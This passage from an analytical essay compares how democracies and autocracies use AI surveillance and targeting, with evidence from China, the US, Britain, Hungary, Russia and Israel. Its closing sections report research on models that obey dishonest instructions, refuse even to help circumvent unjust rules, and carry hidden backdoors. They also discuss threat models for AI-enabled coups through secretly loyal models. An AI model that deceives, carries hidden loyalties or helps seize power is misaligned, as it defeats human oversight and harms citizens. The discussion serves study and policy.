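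Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events, was followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. But something else, such as rapid local growth, could have caused both.

The economists used the weather to deal with this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a protest also breaks out in a particular prefecture, but they give police no obvious reason to buy software. The team estimated how much unrest local weather would produce when there were protests elsewhere, and found that police bought more software after that unrest. The effect was nearly twice as large as in the simple comparison. Without the information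 about protests elsewhere, weather did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption that weather affects purchases only through unrest.

Police buy the most facial recognition where people protest most, so comparing prefectures with and without it would not show whether the purchases worked. The study instead compared how much unrest rose across prefectures during weather that makes protests more likely. In prefectures where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it raised unrest by at least half less. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks.

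This is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate is a quarter, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. Police did not receive the tools at random, so the prefectures that bought the most may have differed in ways the team could not measure. The unrest data come from news reports, and police who are better at stopping protests may also be better at keeping them out of the news. The economists answer that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

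The contracts also helped the companies. A firm that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about 10 more software products (49%) over the next two years, and about half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also about three times as likely to start exporting as firms that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. Companies without contracts did not lose out, so the police money does not seem to have just shifted innovation between firms. The economists suggest that access to government data, such as street video, partly explains why the contracts were so valuable.

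Autocracy therefore need not slow a country's AI industry, though many economists would have expected it to. The finding may not extend to language models, because developers train them mostly on public text and Beijing's rules make them less useful on political subjects. The study covers only China, so it cannot show whether facial recognition would suppress protest less in a democracy.

### Who buys from China and who buys from the United States

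The same economists then studied the trade in surveillance AI in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started from Feldstein's sources, added company announcements and news reports, and identified 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. They classified buyers using another academic rating of political systems, from the Polity project, and grouped every country that fell short of a mature democracy with the autocracies.

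| Average deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought twice as much surveillance AI in total, mainly because they are richer. The economists also report that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is relative to other advanced technologies, such as robotics, which these countries buy less of. When countries are similarly wealthy and similarly far from the seller, the two groups are almost equally likely to buy surveillance AI, which agrees with Feldstein's count.

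China and the United States differ more as sellers of surveillance AI than democracies and autocracies do as buyers. After accounting for wealth and distance, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. It showed no such leaning in other advanced technologies. The United States sold to both groups at about the same rate. One possible reason is that a few American companies refuse some sales, but only 3 of the 23 in the data had announced such a policy, and China's leaning predates the first announcement, in 2018. American companies may also keep embarrassing sales quiet, although firms from both countries have published press releases about deals with Gulf monarchies.

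Weak democracies and autocracies bought more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest, but mature democracies did not. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, a weak democracy or autocracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in such years, but not more American surveillance AI or more of China's other advanced technology.

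The economists also built an index of election quality in the buying countries, based on whether opposition parties could run, the media were biased, voting was peaceful and monitors were present. Among weak democracies and autocracies, those that had bought more of the technology from China in years of unrest had larger falls in their scores between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Each standard deviation of these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is large given that the index's standard deviation across countries is 0.7. Mature democracies that bought the same technology showed no clear decline.

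The results for American technology fit the values premise poorly. When weak democracies and autocracies bought surveillance AI from the United States in years of unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much as after Chinese purchases, though the estimate for American purchases is less certain. The buyer's institutions mattered more than the seller's nationality. An American lead might still reduce the harm, because American firms have not sold more to governments facing unrest.

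These figures also do not show that the technology caused the decline. The economists think that governments set on tightening control probably bought the tools and weakened elections as part of the same effort. They add that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. With so few countries, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

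### Sellers in democracies

The use of commercial spyware, which secretly extracts messages and files from a person's phone, is more closely linked to regime type than the use of AI surveillance is. The Carnegie Endowment counted 74 governments that had bought spyware or forensic tools for searching seized devices between 2011 and 2023, of which 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. But some democracies may not need to buy these tools because their intelligence agencies build their own.

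Woodhams and O'Donnell found in *The Global Spyware Market Index* that 86% of the companies making spyware were based in countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit rates as full or flawed democracies. They published this on a site that reviews privacy software, and the figure is several years old.

Governments that want surveillance also tend to buy from several countries at once. Feldstein found that Saudi Arabia had hired Huawei to build safe cities while buying facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE. Huawei is still a particular concern because it had supplied AI surveillance technology to at least 50 countries by 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

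American companies, including Amazon, IBM and Dell, also helped to build China's surveillance system (Kang, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) found that over 25 years American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress. Its reporters spoke to more than 100 sources and obtained leaked internal and classified documents (FIPA, *How the AP uncovered US Big Tech's role in China's digital police*). They found that Chinese police and state-owned defence contractors had designed the system with American firms, above all IBM, and that some firms had pitched their products directly as tools for controlling citizens.

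The system now confines tens of thousands of people officials have labelled troublemakers. Some cannot leave their province, and others cannot always leave their homes. Companies had answered earlier reports by saying they did not know how customers used their products or were not responsible for it, which is hard to believe of a firm that advertised population control to the police.

The Associated Press concluded that American companies had "to a large degree" designed and built China's surveillance state. This describes the system's origins better than its present, since Chinese manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua no longer depend on American designs and sell cameras worldwide. The US government has restricted exports to some Chinese companies because of abuses in Xinjiang, but only after China had learned to make much of the technology itself. The history also weakens one version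 of the values premise, the idea that technology made in a democracy carries democratic values.

### Does regime type predict harm?

None of these datasets counts wrongful arrests, detentions or people scared out of protesting. The 2025 trade study comes closest to measuring harm because it tracks elections in the buying countries, but it does not identify the cause of what happened to them. Feldstein reports from earlier research that governments that curtail political liberties are much more likely to abuse surveillance technology afterwards. This supports the values premise more directly than camera counts could. But political liberties are part of what makes a country a democracy, so the finding does not show which institution prevents abuse, or whether that institution would stop a determined government.

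A direct test of how regime type affects the use of AI surveillance would need the number of people detained, fined or questioned because of an alert, in enough democracies and autocracies to compare them. London's police publish such figures but Moscow's do not, so any global dataset would be badly biased toward places that disclose them. Researchers could instead study one technology in countries that differ in a single institution, such as whether a judge must approve a search. In 2022 Feldstein quoted the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance technology outside China "thin to nonexistent". The trade study has since added some evidence on elections, but none on individual victims.

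### V-Dem's rating of the United States

If the buyer's institutions determine how much damage surveillance does, the condition of American institutions matters as much as China's exports. V-Dem asks academics and other specialists detailed questions about each country and uses a statistical model to combine their answers into scores from 0 to 1. V-Dem classifies a country as an electoral democracy only if it scores above 0.5 for electoral democracy. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 for civil liberties and limits on the executive, and have predictable law enforcement and access to justice.

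The United States now meets only the lower standard. Its liberal democracy score fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 Report Finds Unprecedented U.S. Democratic Decline Under Trump* (2026). V-Dem's researchers blame the concentration of power in the presidency, pressure on judges, political control of oversight bodies and intimidation of the media and universities. They rate US freedom of expression at its lowest level since the Second World War. They still consider American elections free and fair, but call the speed of the decline "unprecedented in modern history", according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026).

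Critics doubt that expert judgements can measure such changes precisely. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that countable measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and that the news might have made experts more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that they found little evidence of this in their data. The problem could be greater for the United States in 2025, because many of the experts are academics and the Trump administration was in open conflict with universities. But much of what they reacted to is on the public record, including the president's dismissal of more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

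The United States could come to resemble the weak democracies in the trade data, where governments facing unrest bought more surveillance AI and elections got worse. But a democracy score does not determine what a government does, and many of those countries never had courts as strong as America's. The trade data would miss most of the evidence of such a change because they cover only deals between countries, and American agencies buy much of their surveillance software from American companies, as ICE does from Palantir.

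## What the cases share and where they differ

No dataset counts the people governments have harmed with AI, so comparisons of democracies and autocracies have to rely mainly on individual cases. The table gives the answers to the five questions for each case. It leaves out China's army, which has not used these tools in a war.

| Case | Whom the state targets | Legal basis | Scale | Who can object | Stopped or reversed? |
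|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's policing platform | Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims | Vague counter-terrorism law, no court approval | Up to a million people in camps | Almost nobody | Not by anyone outside the party |
| Chinese chatbot rules | Everyone who uses a chatbot in China | 2023 regulation | 611 registered services by late 2025 | No known challenge | No |
| US rules on chatbots for agencies | Companies that sell to the government | Executive order | Federal contracts only | Vendors, who can sell elsewhere | No |
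| US immigration enforcement | Non-citizens, and some citizens | Immigration law, with disputed data sharing | About 70,000 in detention in early 2026 | Those affected, states, the press | Student records restored, some arrests limited, software still in use |
| London's cameras | People on a police watchlist | General police powers and the Met's own policy | More than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests in 2025 | Anyone, in court | Watchlist narrowed in 2024 |
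| Hungary's Pride ban | Marchers | 2025 law | At least 100,000 marchers | Marchers, voters, rights groups | March allowed in 2026, search power kept |
| Moscow's cameras | Suspects, protesters, conscripts | No duty to record or disclose use | 595 known cases against dissenters by August 2023 | Courts, at some risk to the person who sues | No |
| Israeli targeting in Gaza | Suspected militants | The army's reading of the laws of war | About 37,000 names on one list | Officers and journalists, but not Gazans | One supplier cut off some services |
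| Russian drones in Ukraine | Military targets, and civilians near Kherson | None for the attacks on civilians | Unknown | Nobody inside Russia with any effect | No |
| US targeting in Iran | Military sites | Laws of war and internal rules | About 1,000 targets in the first day | Congress and the press, afterwards | No |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | A supplier that refused contract terms | Two supply-chain laws | One company, all federal agencies | The company, in two courts | Government-wide ban struck down, Pentagon's exclusion upheld |

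### What the governments have in common

Police in all these countries want to identify people from a face, phone or number plate, and they buy similar software for it. They also want to connect records that officials collected for different purposes. Xinjiang's platform linked them by national identity number. American agencies began with files that weren't designed to fit together, and are now trying to connect them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a WIRED report from February 2026 that DHS wants a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its enforcement agencies. Engineers might first have to convert the old records or rebuild them with a new algorithm. Incompatible databases have therefore given Americans some accidental protection, which DHS can remove without asking a judge.

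Few agencies can show that their tools are accurate. Of the police forces compared here, only London's publishes its false alerts. Israel's army checked only a sample of Lavender's names. WIRED found that Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that ICE agents carry, cannot verify who a person is. DHS approved it after dismantling its central privacy reviews and dropping its department-wide limits on facial recognition.

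Governments also tend to extend these tools beyond their first purpose. Moscow first used its cameras to find criminals, then people who broke lockdown, then protesters, then conscripts. According to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Hungarian police could use facial recognition for minor offences only if the offence carried a possible jail term, until the 2025 law allowed it for all minor offences. American officers first used face matching mostly at ports of entry, where they have to check identity anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* describes a complaint by Illinois and Chicago that agents may now scan anyone they encounter, and that person's associates, without suspicion. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, even if they match nobody.

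The harm falls mostly on people with little political power, such as Uyghurs, migrants, Gazans and gay Hungarians. DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota in early 2026, and Minneapolis estimated that the operation led to 4,000 arrests and cost the city and its residents $700 million. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app affected some racial groups there more than others. Nobody has published a count of the scans by race, so the size of the disparity is unknown. Hungary's marchers escaped punishment because so many people joined them.

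### Scale and severity

At the peak, the authorities in Xinjiang held up to one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. ICE's 70,000 detainees were about one in 200 of the estimated 14 million people in the United States without full legal status, or about one-fifteenth of the Xinjiang rate. The comparison is rough because the American figure is for a single moment, and many more people pass through detention in a year. Some ICE detainees also face deportation to countries where they would be in danger. But most have a hearing or can ask for one, while detainees in Xinjiang had no hearings and no way to ask for them.

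China's record on domestic repression looks much worse than America's, but the ranking changes if the comparison includes war. Israel's use of AI was probably the deadliest of these cases, though nobody knows how many people in Gaza died in strikes on targets that software first identified. Russia's attacks on civilians near Kherson were more clearly criminal, but the pilots did not need AI to carry them out.

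### Whether critics may speak

Critics of the platform in Xinjiang had to leave the country or leak documents anonymously. American critics publish under their own names, but the Trump administration has tried to silence some of them. In 2025 it demanded that technology companies remove tools that people used to report sightings of immigration agents. Two people affected, the founder of a Chicago Facebook group and the maker of an app called Eyes Up, sued. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso concluded that officials had in effect threatened Apple and Facebook with prosecution, the Miami Herald reports. According to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*, he found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the government had suppressed protected speech. In May he ordered officials to stop pressuring the companies.

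The American government's attempts at censorship resemble what autocratic governments do, but its targets could challenge them in court and win. Orbán's Hungary was somewhere in between. Its Sovereignty Protection Office investigated journalists and organisations that received foreign money, including Transparency International's Hungarian branch. They kept working, but an adviser to the EU's top court concluded in February 2026 that the office's powers could lead journalists to censor themselves.

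### What happens when a government loses an election

Hungary is the only one of these countries where voters have removed the government that introduced a disputed use of AI. The new government came to power in May 2026, and officials' conduct changed within weeks. Agence Europe's *Budapest Pride 2026 authorised* (2026) reports that police announced on 29 May that they would not ban that year's Budapest Pride march. On 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor and against Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a march in Pécs, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Freedom prevails*. At the end of June parliament voted to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, as Human Rights Watch had recommended.

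The law changed more slowly. Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* (2026) reported in May that the government did not intend to repeal the assembly restrictions immediately. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions of the 2021 child protection law, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) calls the first significant reversal of Orbán's curbs. There has been no report that parliament also withdrew the wider power to use facial recognition, and no court has ruled on it. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs, and that the use was still unchallenged a year later. A future government could start using the power again without passing a new law.

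Elections can also remove safeguards, as when a new defense secretary moved to close the Pentagon office that worked to reduce civilian casualties. A change of government lets new leaders correct mistakes, including what they see as too many limits. China has had the same ruling party since 1949, so its policy changes only when the party decides to change it.

### How often a check worked

By a strict count, there are six cases in which someone outside the agency made officials drop or narrow a use of software, or took a tool away from them. The count includes simple data matching because the students' case is too informative to leave out.

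| What changed | Who forced it | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE restored foreign students' records (2025) | Students and judges | Weeks | Nothing of that decision |
| Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit (2025) | Journalists, staff, the company | About seven weeks after the main report | The recordings, apparently with another provider |
| The Met narrowed its watchlist (2024) | Two claimants | Four months after they sued | The cameras, in wider use |
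| DHS dropped machine learning vetting (2018) | Public outcry | Under a year | The aim, which ICE revived in 2025 |
| Hungary's police allowed the march (2026) | Marchers and voters | 14 months after the ban | The search power |
| Welsh police tightened their rules (2020) | One claimant | More than two and a half years after the first scan | The cameras |

Only the students got everything back, and they had an unusual advantage, because each learned of the decision and could show the harm it did. Someone whose face is in a database, or whose neighbourhood appears on a map of targets, often does not know this.

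Several well-known victories are not on the list, because none is known to have narrowed what officials do with software. They include the Oregon ruling on arrests, the order on Medicaid data, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the changes to OpenAI's contract and Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic. No court in any of the cases has permanently taken a tool away from a government.

Courts also depend on officials to obey them. A federal judge in California held the government in contempt for not letting experts copy the contents of agents' phones for a lawsuit about arrest tactics. Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* puts the fine at $500 a day. That is $182,500 a year, which is trivial for a federal department.

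Even so, there were six, and no such case is known in China or Russia. Four of the six happened in Britain and the United States, and an American company was responsible for the one that affected Israel. Hungary's case is hard to place in a comparison by regime type, because V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy when the marchers defied the ban. But the government could still lose elections, and that mattered more than the classification.

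Pressure from abroad can sometimes restrain a government when domestic checks cannot. *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) argues that autocracies are more sensitive to international criticism than democracies. Voters in a democracy already hear about abuses from the opposition and the press, so they learn less from a foreign report. After the Xinjiang camps were exposed abroad, Beijing announced that everyone in them had "graduated", which is consistent with the paper's argument. But the party may have been planning to wind the camps down anyway, and it kept the surveillance and the policies behind them.

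### Citizens and outsiders

Democracies restrain themselves much more when they deal with their own citizens than when they deal with migrants or with foreigners abroad. Of the six successful checks, three mainly protected citizens and residents (in Wales, London and Hungary), and two protected non-citizens who were in the United States or wanted to enter it. Only Microsoft's decision protected people in another territory, and no court or legislature was involved in it.

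The same distinction applies to the private safeguards. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its ban on mass surveillance, but that ban, like OpenAI's, covered only Americans.

Autocrats, unlike democratic leaders, put domestic surveillance first, because their own citizens are the people most likely to overthrow them. China's and Russia's police built their largest AI systems to watch people at home. Comparing domestic surveillance therefore makes China look worse, while comparing wartime targeting makes the United States and Israel look worse, so a writer can reach either conclusion by choosing which to emphasise.

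For most people in the world, what matters is how each state treats outsiders, since nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. In 2026 the United States used AI to help bomb Iran and seize Venezuela's president. China has fought no comparable war recently, but it threatens Taiwan, people connected to its government have tried to monitor protests in the West, and its companies' surveillance exports lean towards less democratic buyers.

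The two records concern different dangers, so they don't cancel out. Xinjiang is the best evidence of how the CCP treats people it controls completely and regards as a threat, and a foreign population under its direct rule could expect something similar if it resisted. For people in that position, the case for an American lead is strong. But most outsiders would never come under either country's direct rule. They would face the leading country's bombs, spying and exports, and the evidence that an American lead would be better for them in those respects is weak. Some of them, such as the Taiwanese and the Baltic peoples, have good reason to prefer American power, while Iranians and Gazans have good reason not to.

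A government also cannot reliably confine surveillance to outsiders, because an agent has to scan a stranger to find out whether they are a citizen. According to DHS's own privacy analysis, agents may use Mobile Fortify on people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and Bloomberg reported that they have used the app on American protesters. Weak protection for migrants has therefore weakened protection for citizens as well.

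### Visibility bias

Americans know about ICE's mistakes partly because officers testify, states sue and reporters obtain manuals. Political scientists faced a similar problem when measuring whether human rights treaties work, because a government that signs a treaty may attract more scrutiny, which can make its record appear to worsen even if its conduct has not. Clark (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, argues that this distortion extends beyond treaties and may affect human rights measures systematically.

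Factors other than openness also attract attention. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) studied how much Amnesty International wrote about 148 countries between 1986 and 2000. Worse abuses led to more reports, but so did a country's power and media prominence. Ramos, Ron and Thoms (2007) studied human rights coverage in The Economist and Newsweek and found that countries received more if they were repressive, populous, economically developed or already the subject of Amnesty's attention. They found some evidence that political openness mattered, but not in every test. China, Russia and the United States are all powerful and widely covered, so visibility bias may distort comparisons among them less than comparisons with small closed states such as Turkmenistan.

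A second distortion has the opposite effect. When a government hides its conduct, observers may assume the worst and treat a purchase notice as proof that a weapon works. Good Authority's *News coverage of civil conflict is biased in both democracies and autocracies* reports that newspapers in non-democracies favoured the regime in the Libyan civil war, while those in democracies leaned against it. English-speaking readers get most of their information about China from the press in democracies.

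The two distortions can be written together:

documented abuses = r × actual abuses + w

Here r is the share of real abuses that outsiders discover, and w is the number they wrongly attribute to the government. Suppose researchers have documented 100 abuses in each of two states. In the open state, r is a half and w is zero, so the true number is 200. In the closed state, r is a tenth and w is 20, so the true number is (100 − 20) / 0.1, or 800. The figures are invented, but they show why wrongful attributions rarely make up for secrecy, since secrecy cuts the documented count to a fraction of the true number, while wrongful attributions only add to the count.

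Whether the known cases overstate or understate the true total depends on the evidence. Much of the evidence on Xinjiang comes from the government's own internal documents, so few of the claims are false and the true total is probably higher than the known one. Claims about Chinese military AI rest mostly on tenders and patents, which makes exaggeration more likely.

The share of abuses that outsiders discover can also fall in a democracy. By autumn 2025, DHS had removed its facial recognition policy from its website, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. A spokesperson called the removal routine maintenance and said the policy had not changed, but lawmakers could no longer be sure which standards applied. If the American government grows more secretive, fewer of its abuses could be documented even as its conduct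 gets worse.

### Which values differ

Researchers can measure large differences in the values that developers train into models, but these differences explain less of the harm than the other factors do. Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions that American ones answer. But people were detained or killed because officials acted on the results of systems that rank addresses or match faces, which don't express political views.

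Leaders' aims explain much more. Party officials chose to treat a phone call from a sister abroad as suspicious, and Orbán's government chose to treat a march as an offence. But American leaders chose to set arrest targets and deport people for their political opinions, and they tried to punish a company that criticised them. Aims are also the least stable reason to prefer one country over another, because an election can change them within weeks, as Hungary's did.

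The evidence best supports the version of the values premise that rests on checks. Judges, voters, journalists and companies have forced changes in Britain, the United States and Hungary, while nobody outside the ruling party is known to have done so in China. The checks were often slow, and they usually narrowed a programme without ending it. They also depend on officials obeying them, so whether they would survive much stronger AI is a separate question. For now, they favour the United States over China by a wide margin for people living under either government, and by a much smaller margin for everyone else.

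## Whether the differences would last with much stronger AI

Court orders and election results take effect only when officials carry them out, for example by releasing a prisoner, deleting a file or leaving office. If advanced AI could replace police officers, analysts and soldiers, rulers could do more with fewer people, and fewer people could refuse orders. How governments used AI between 2017 and 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how they would use much stronger systems.

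### Rulers and their enforcers

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that he saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour democracy. He expected it to help both sides of any conflict, and to give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because most people will go only so far in treating others inhumanely. Capable enough AI, he wrote, would remove that limit. Drones could follow every citizen, and software could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly.

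A government can fall when many of its enforcers refuse orders at once, though one refusal seldom stops a determined government. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. In Xinjiang, the reluctance of some officers did not stop the detentions. But in Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 marchers pass, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

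Democracies also depend on people refusing orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag the legislators out and had not obeyed. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it. The constitution let parliament overrule him, but the members could vote only because the soldiers hesitated. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him, they could have emptied the chamber before the vote.

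The argument therefore applies to both kinds of government. Enforcers' reluctance is one of the few checks in an autocracy, so AI could remove almost every restraint on the ruler. A democracy has other checks, but its courts and legislature have hardly any force of their own.

Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks democracies with strong AI second on his list of worries, behind the CCP and ahead of AI companies like his own. He thinks a democratic government could get around the laws and norms that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people, because the tools need so few operators. He mainly fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He proposes an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee autonomous weapons. He also wants new civil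 liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaking the constitution.

### Would machines refuse?

Experiments offer some evidence that AI is more obedient than people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025. In one task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent to report for them, and the researchers gave the same instructions to people and to language models. Both followed instructions to report honestly more than 96% of the time. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, 42% of people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In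 a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

The difference between human and machine compliance grows when a plan depends on more people or machines. If a plan had ten steps, each assigned to a different person with a 42% chance of complying, all ten would comply about one time in 6,000. Ten machines that each complied 93% of the time would finish the plan about 48% of the time. Real rulers choose loyal staff and threaten the rest, so the figure for people is much too low. The stakes in the experiments were also small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

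Newer models refuse some requests to help users gain power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests from users who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. The models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from another party. The rate was 13.8% when the loser was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might slow a government that used AI systems to give orders to one another.

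Martorell and colleagues found no detectable effect of the developer's country on how often models refused requests, and the Chinese models, if anything, refused more. This gives little support to the hope that American AI would be harder to misuse for a power grab. The test is weaker evidence about real coups, because the requests did not specify means and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

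Models can also be too obedient to rules. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 18 model configurations for help in getting around rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule, but they often still didn't help. An official with the same habit would have processed all the paperwork for the repression in Xinjiang. A government could also train a model to obey orders it would otherwise refuse, so the behaviour of public chatbots sets no firm limit on what a state's own systems would do.

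### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Each replacement can look like an ordinary way to save money or react faster. Once the systems do enough of the work, the leader could ignore an election result or a court ruling without needing anyone's support.

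**Hidden loyalties.** Someone who controls an AI company could train its models to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. Armies and government agencies might then buy the models, and if the models help build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Part of this has worked in a laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody is known to have hidden a loyalty to a person in a deployed model.

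A few people inside a company or government could have exclusive access to a much more capable model than anyone else has, and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, hack opponents and persuade the public. If AI speeds up AI research, their lead could widen before outsiders know about it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and to enforce them against their own executives. They also want companies to audit models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to require official AI systems to obey the law instead of an individual, oversee the leading AI projects, and buy critical systems from several suppliers so that one corrupted model cannot control an army.

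These measures would have drawbacks. For example, giving more people access to a dangerous capability makes it easier to steal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also makes it harder for companies to enforce their own rules. A contract for "all lawful uses" still formally rules out a coup, but the people giving the orders would decide what was lawful.

The same methods would work in China, and they would make a difference even though Xi Jinping already commands the party, the army and the police. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, other leaders used his own guards to arrest his closest political allies, and the country soon changed course. Security forces that stayed loyal to Mao's instructions after his death would have prevented this. For people abroad, an AI-enabled coup in Washington would do more to shrink the value gap than the same methods would in China, because the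 United States has more checks on power that a coup could remove.

### The chance that a democracy survives

Even without AI, democracies collapse. If the chance of collapse is p each year, the chance that a democracy survives t years without a break is:

survival = (1 − p)^t

At 1% a year, survival over 50 years is about 61%. It reaches even odds after 69 years and falls below 1% after 459.

Measured rates lie on both sides of that figure. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy with an income per person above $6,055, in 1985 dollars, had collapsed between 1950 and 1990. Those countries had a combined 736 years of democracy, and that record is compatible with any yearly collapse rate up to about 0.4%. Vanessa Boese and colleagues at V-Dem counted 36 collapses between 1993 and 2019. With roughly 90 democracies at a time, that is about 1.5% a year.

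| Yearly chance of collapse | Survival over 50 years | Survival over 459 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (highest rate that fits rich democracies, 1950–1990) | 82% | 16% |
| 1% (example) | 61% | 1% |
| 1.5% (all democracies, 1993–2019) | 47% | 0.1% |

The lower rate may understate the risk to American democracy. Hungary was well above the income threshold when V-Dem stopped classing it as a democracy. Boese and colleagues also found that only one in five democracies avoided collapse once a sustained decline had begun. In its 2026 report, the V-Dem Institute newly identified democratic declines in the United States, Britain and Italy, among other countries. V-Dem puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, according to Democracy Without Borders, which promotes global democracy. Many of the democracies that collapsed were young and poor, though, so one in five is probably too pessimistic for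 the United States.

### What lock-in changes

Collapse has usually been reversible. Hungarians voted out the government that had weakened their democracy, and Taiwan became a democracy after 38 years of martial law. Suppose that an autocracy has a chance q of becoming a democracy each year. Compare a country that starts as a democracy with one that starts as an autocracy. The gap between their chances of being a democracy after t years is:

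gap = (1 − p − q)^t

If p is 1% and q is 2%, the gap shrinks from 100 percentage points at the start to 74 after ten years, 22 after fifty and 5 after a hundred. On these assumptions, the regime type of the country that leads today matters a lot for a few decades but very little after a century.

Lock-in means that nobody can remove a ruler or a set of values any longer, so p and q both fall to zero. If advanced AI made lock-in possible after five years, the gap would stay at 86 points permanently instead of fading, which is the best argument for caring who wins.

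But the period just before lock-in is also when a coup would be easiest. If a small group had a 30% chance of seizing power in the democracy during those years, the permanent gap would fall from 86 points to 60. Voters could not undo such a coup. The 2% and the 30% are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either. The calculation also assumes that all democracies are equally good and all autocracies equally bad.

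Lock-in could also protect democracy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which a coalition of democracies turns a lead in AI into a durable advantage, and dissidents everywhere can use AI that their governments cannot censor. He warns in his later essay that a balance of power between states would not be enough, because several autocracies could each repress their own people permanently without conquering one another. No one knows whether either outcome is technically possible, since no government has had AI that could run its police and army without people.

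### The case for a lasting difference

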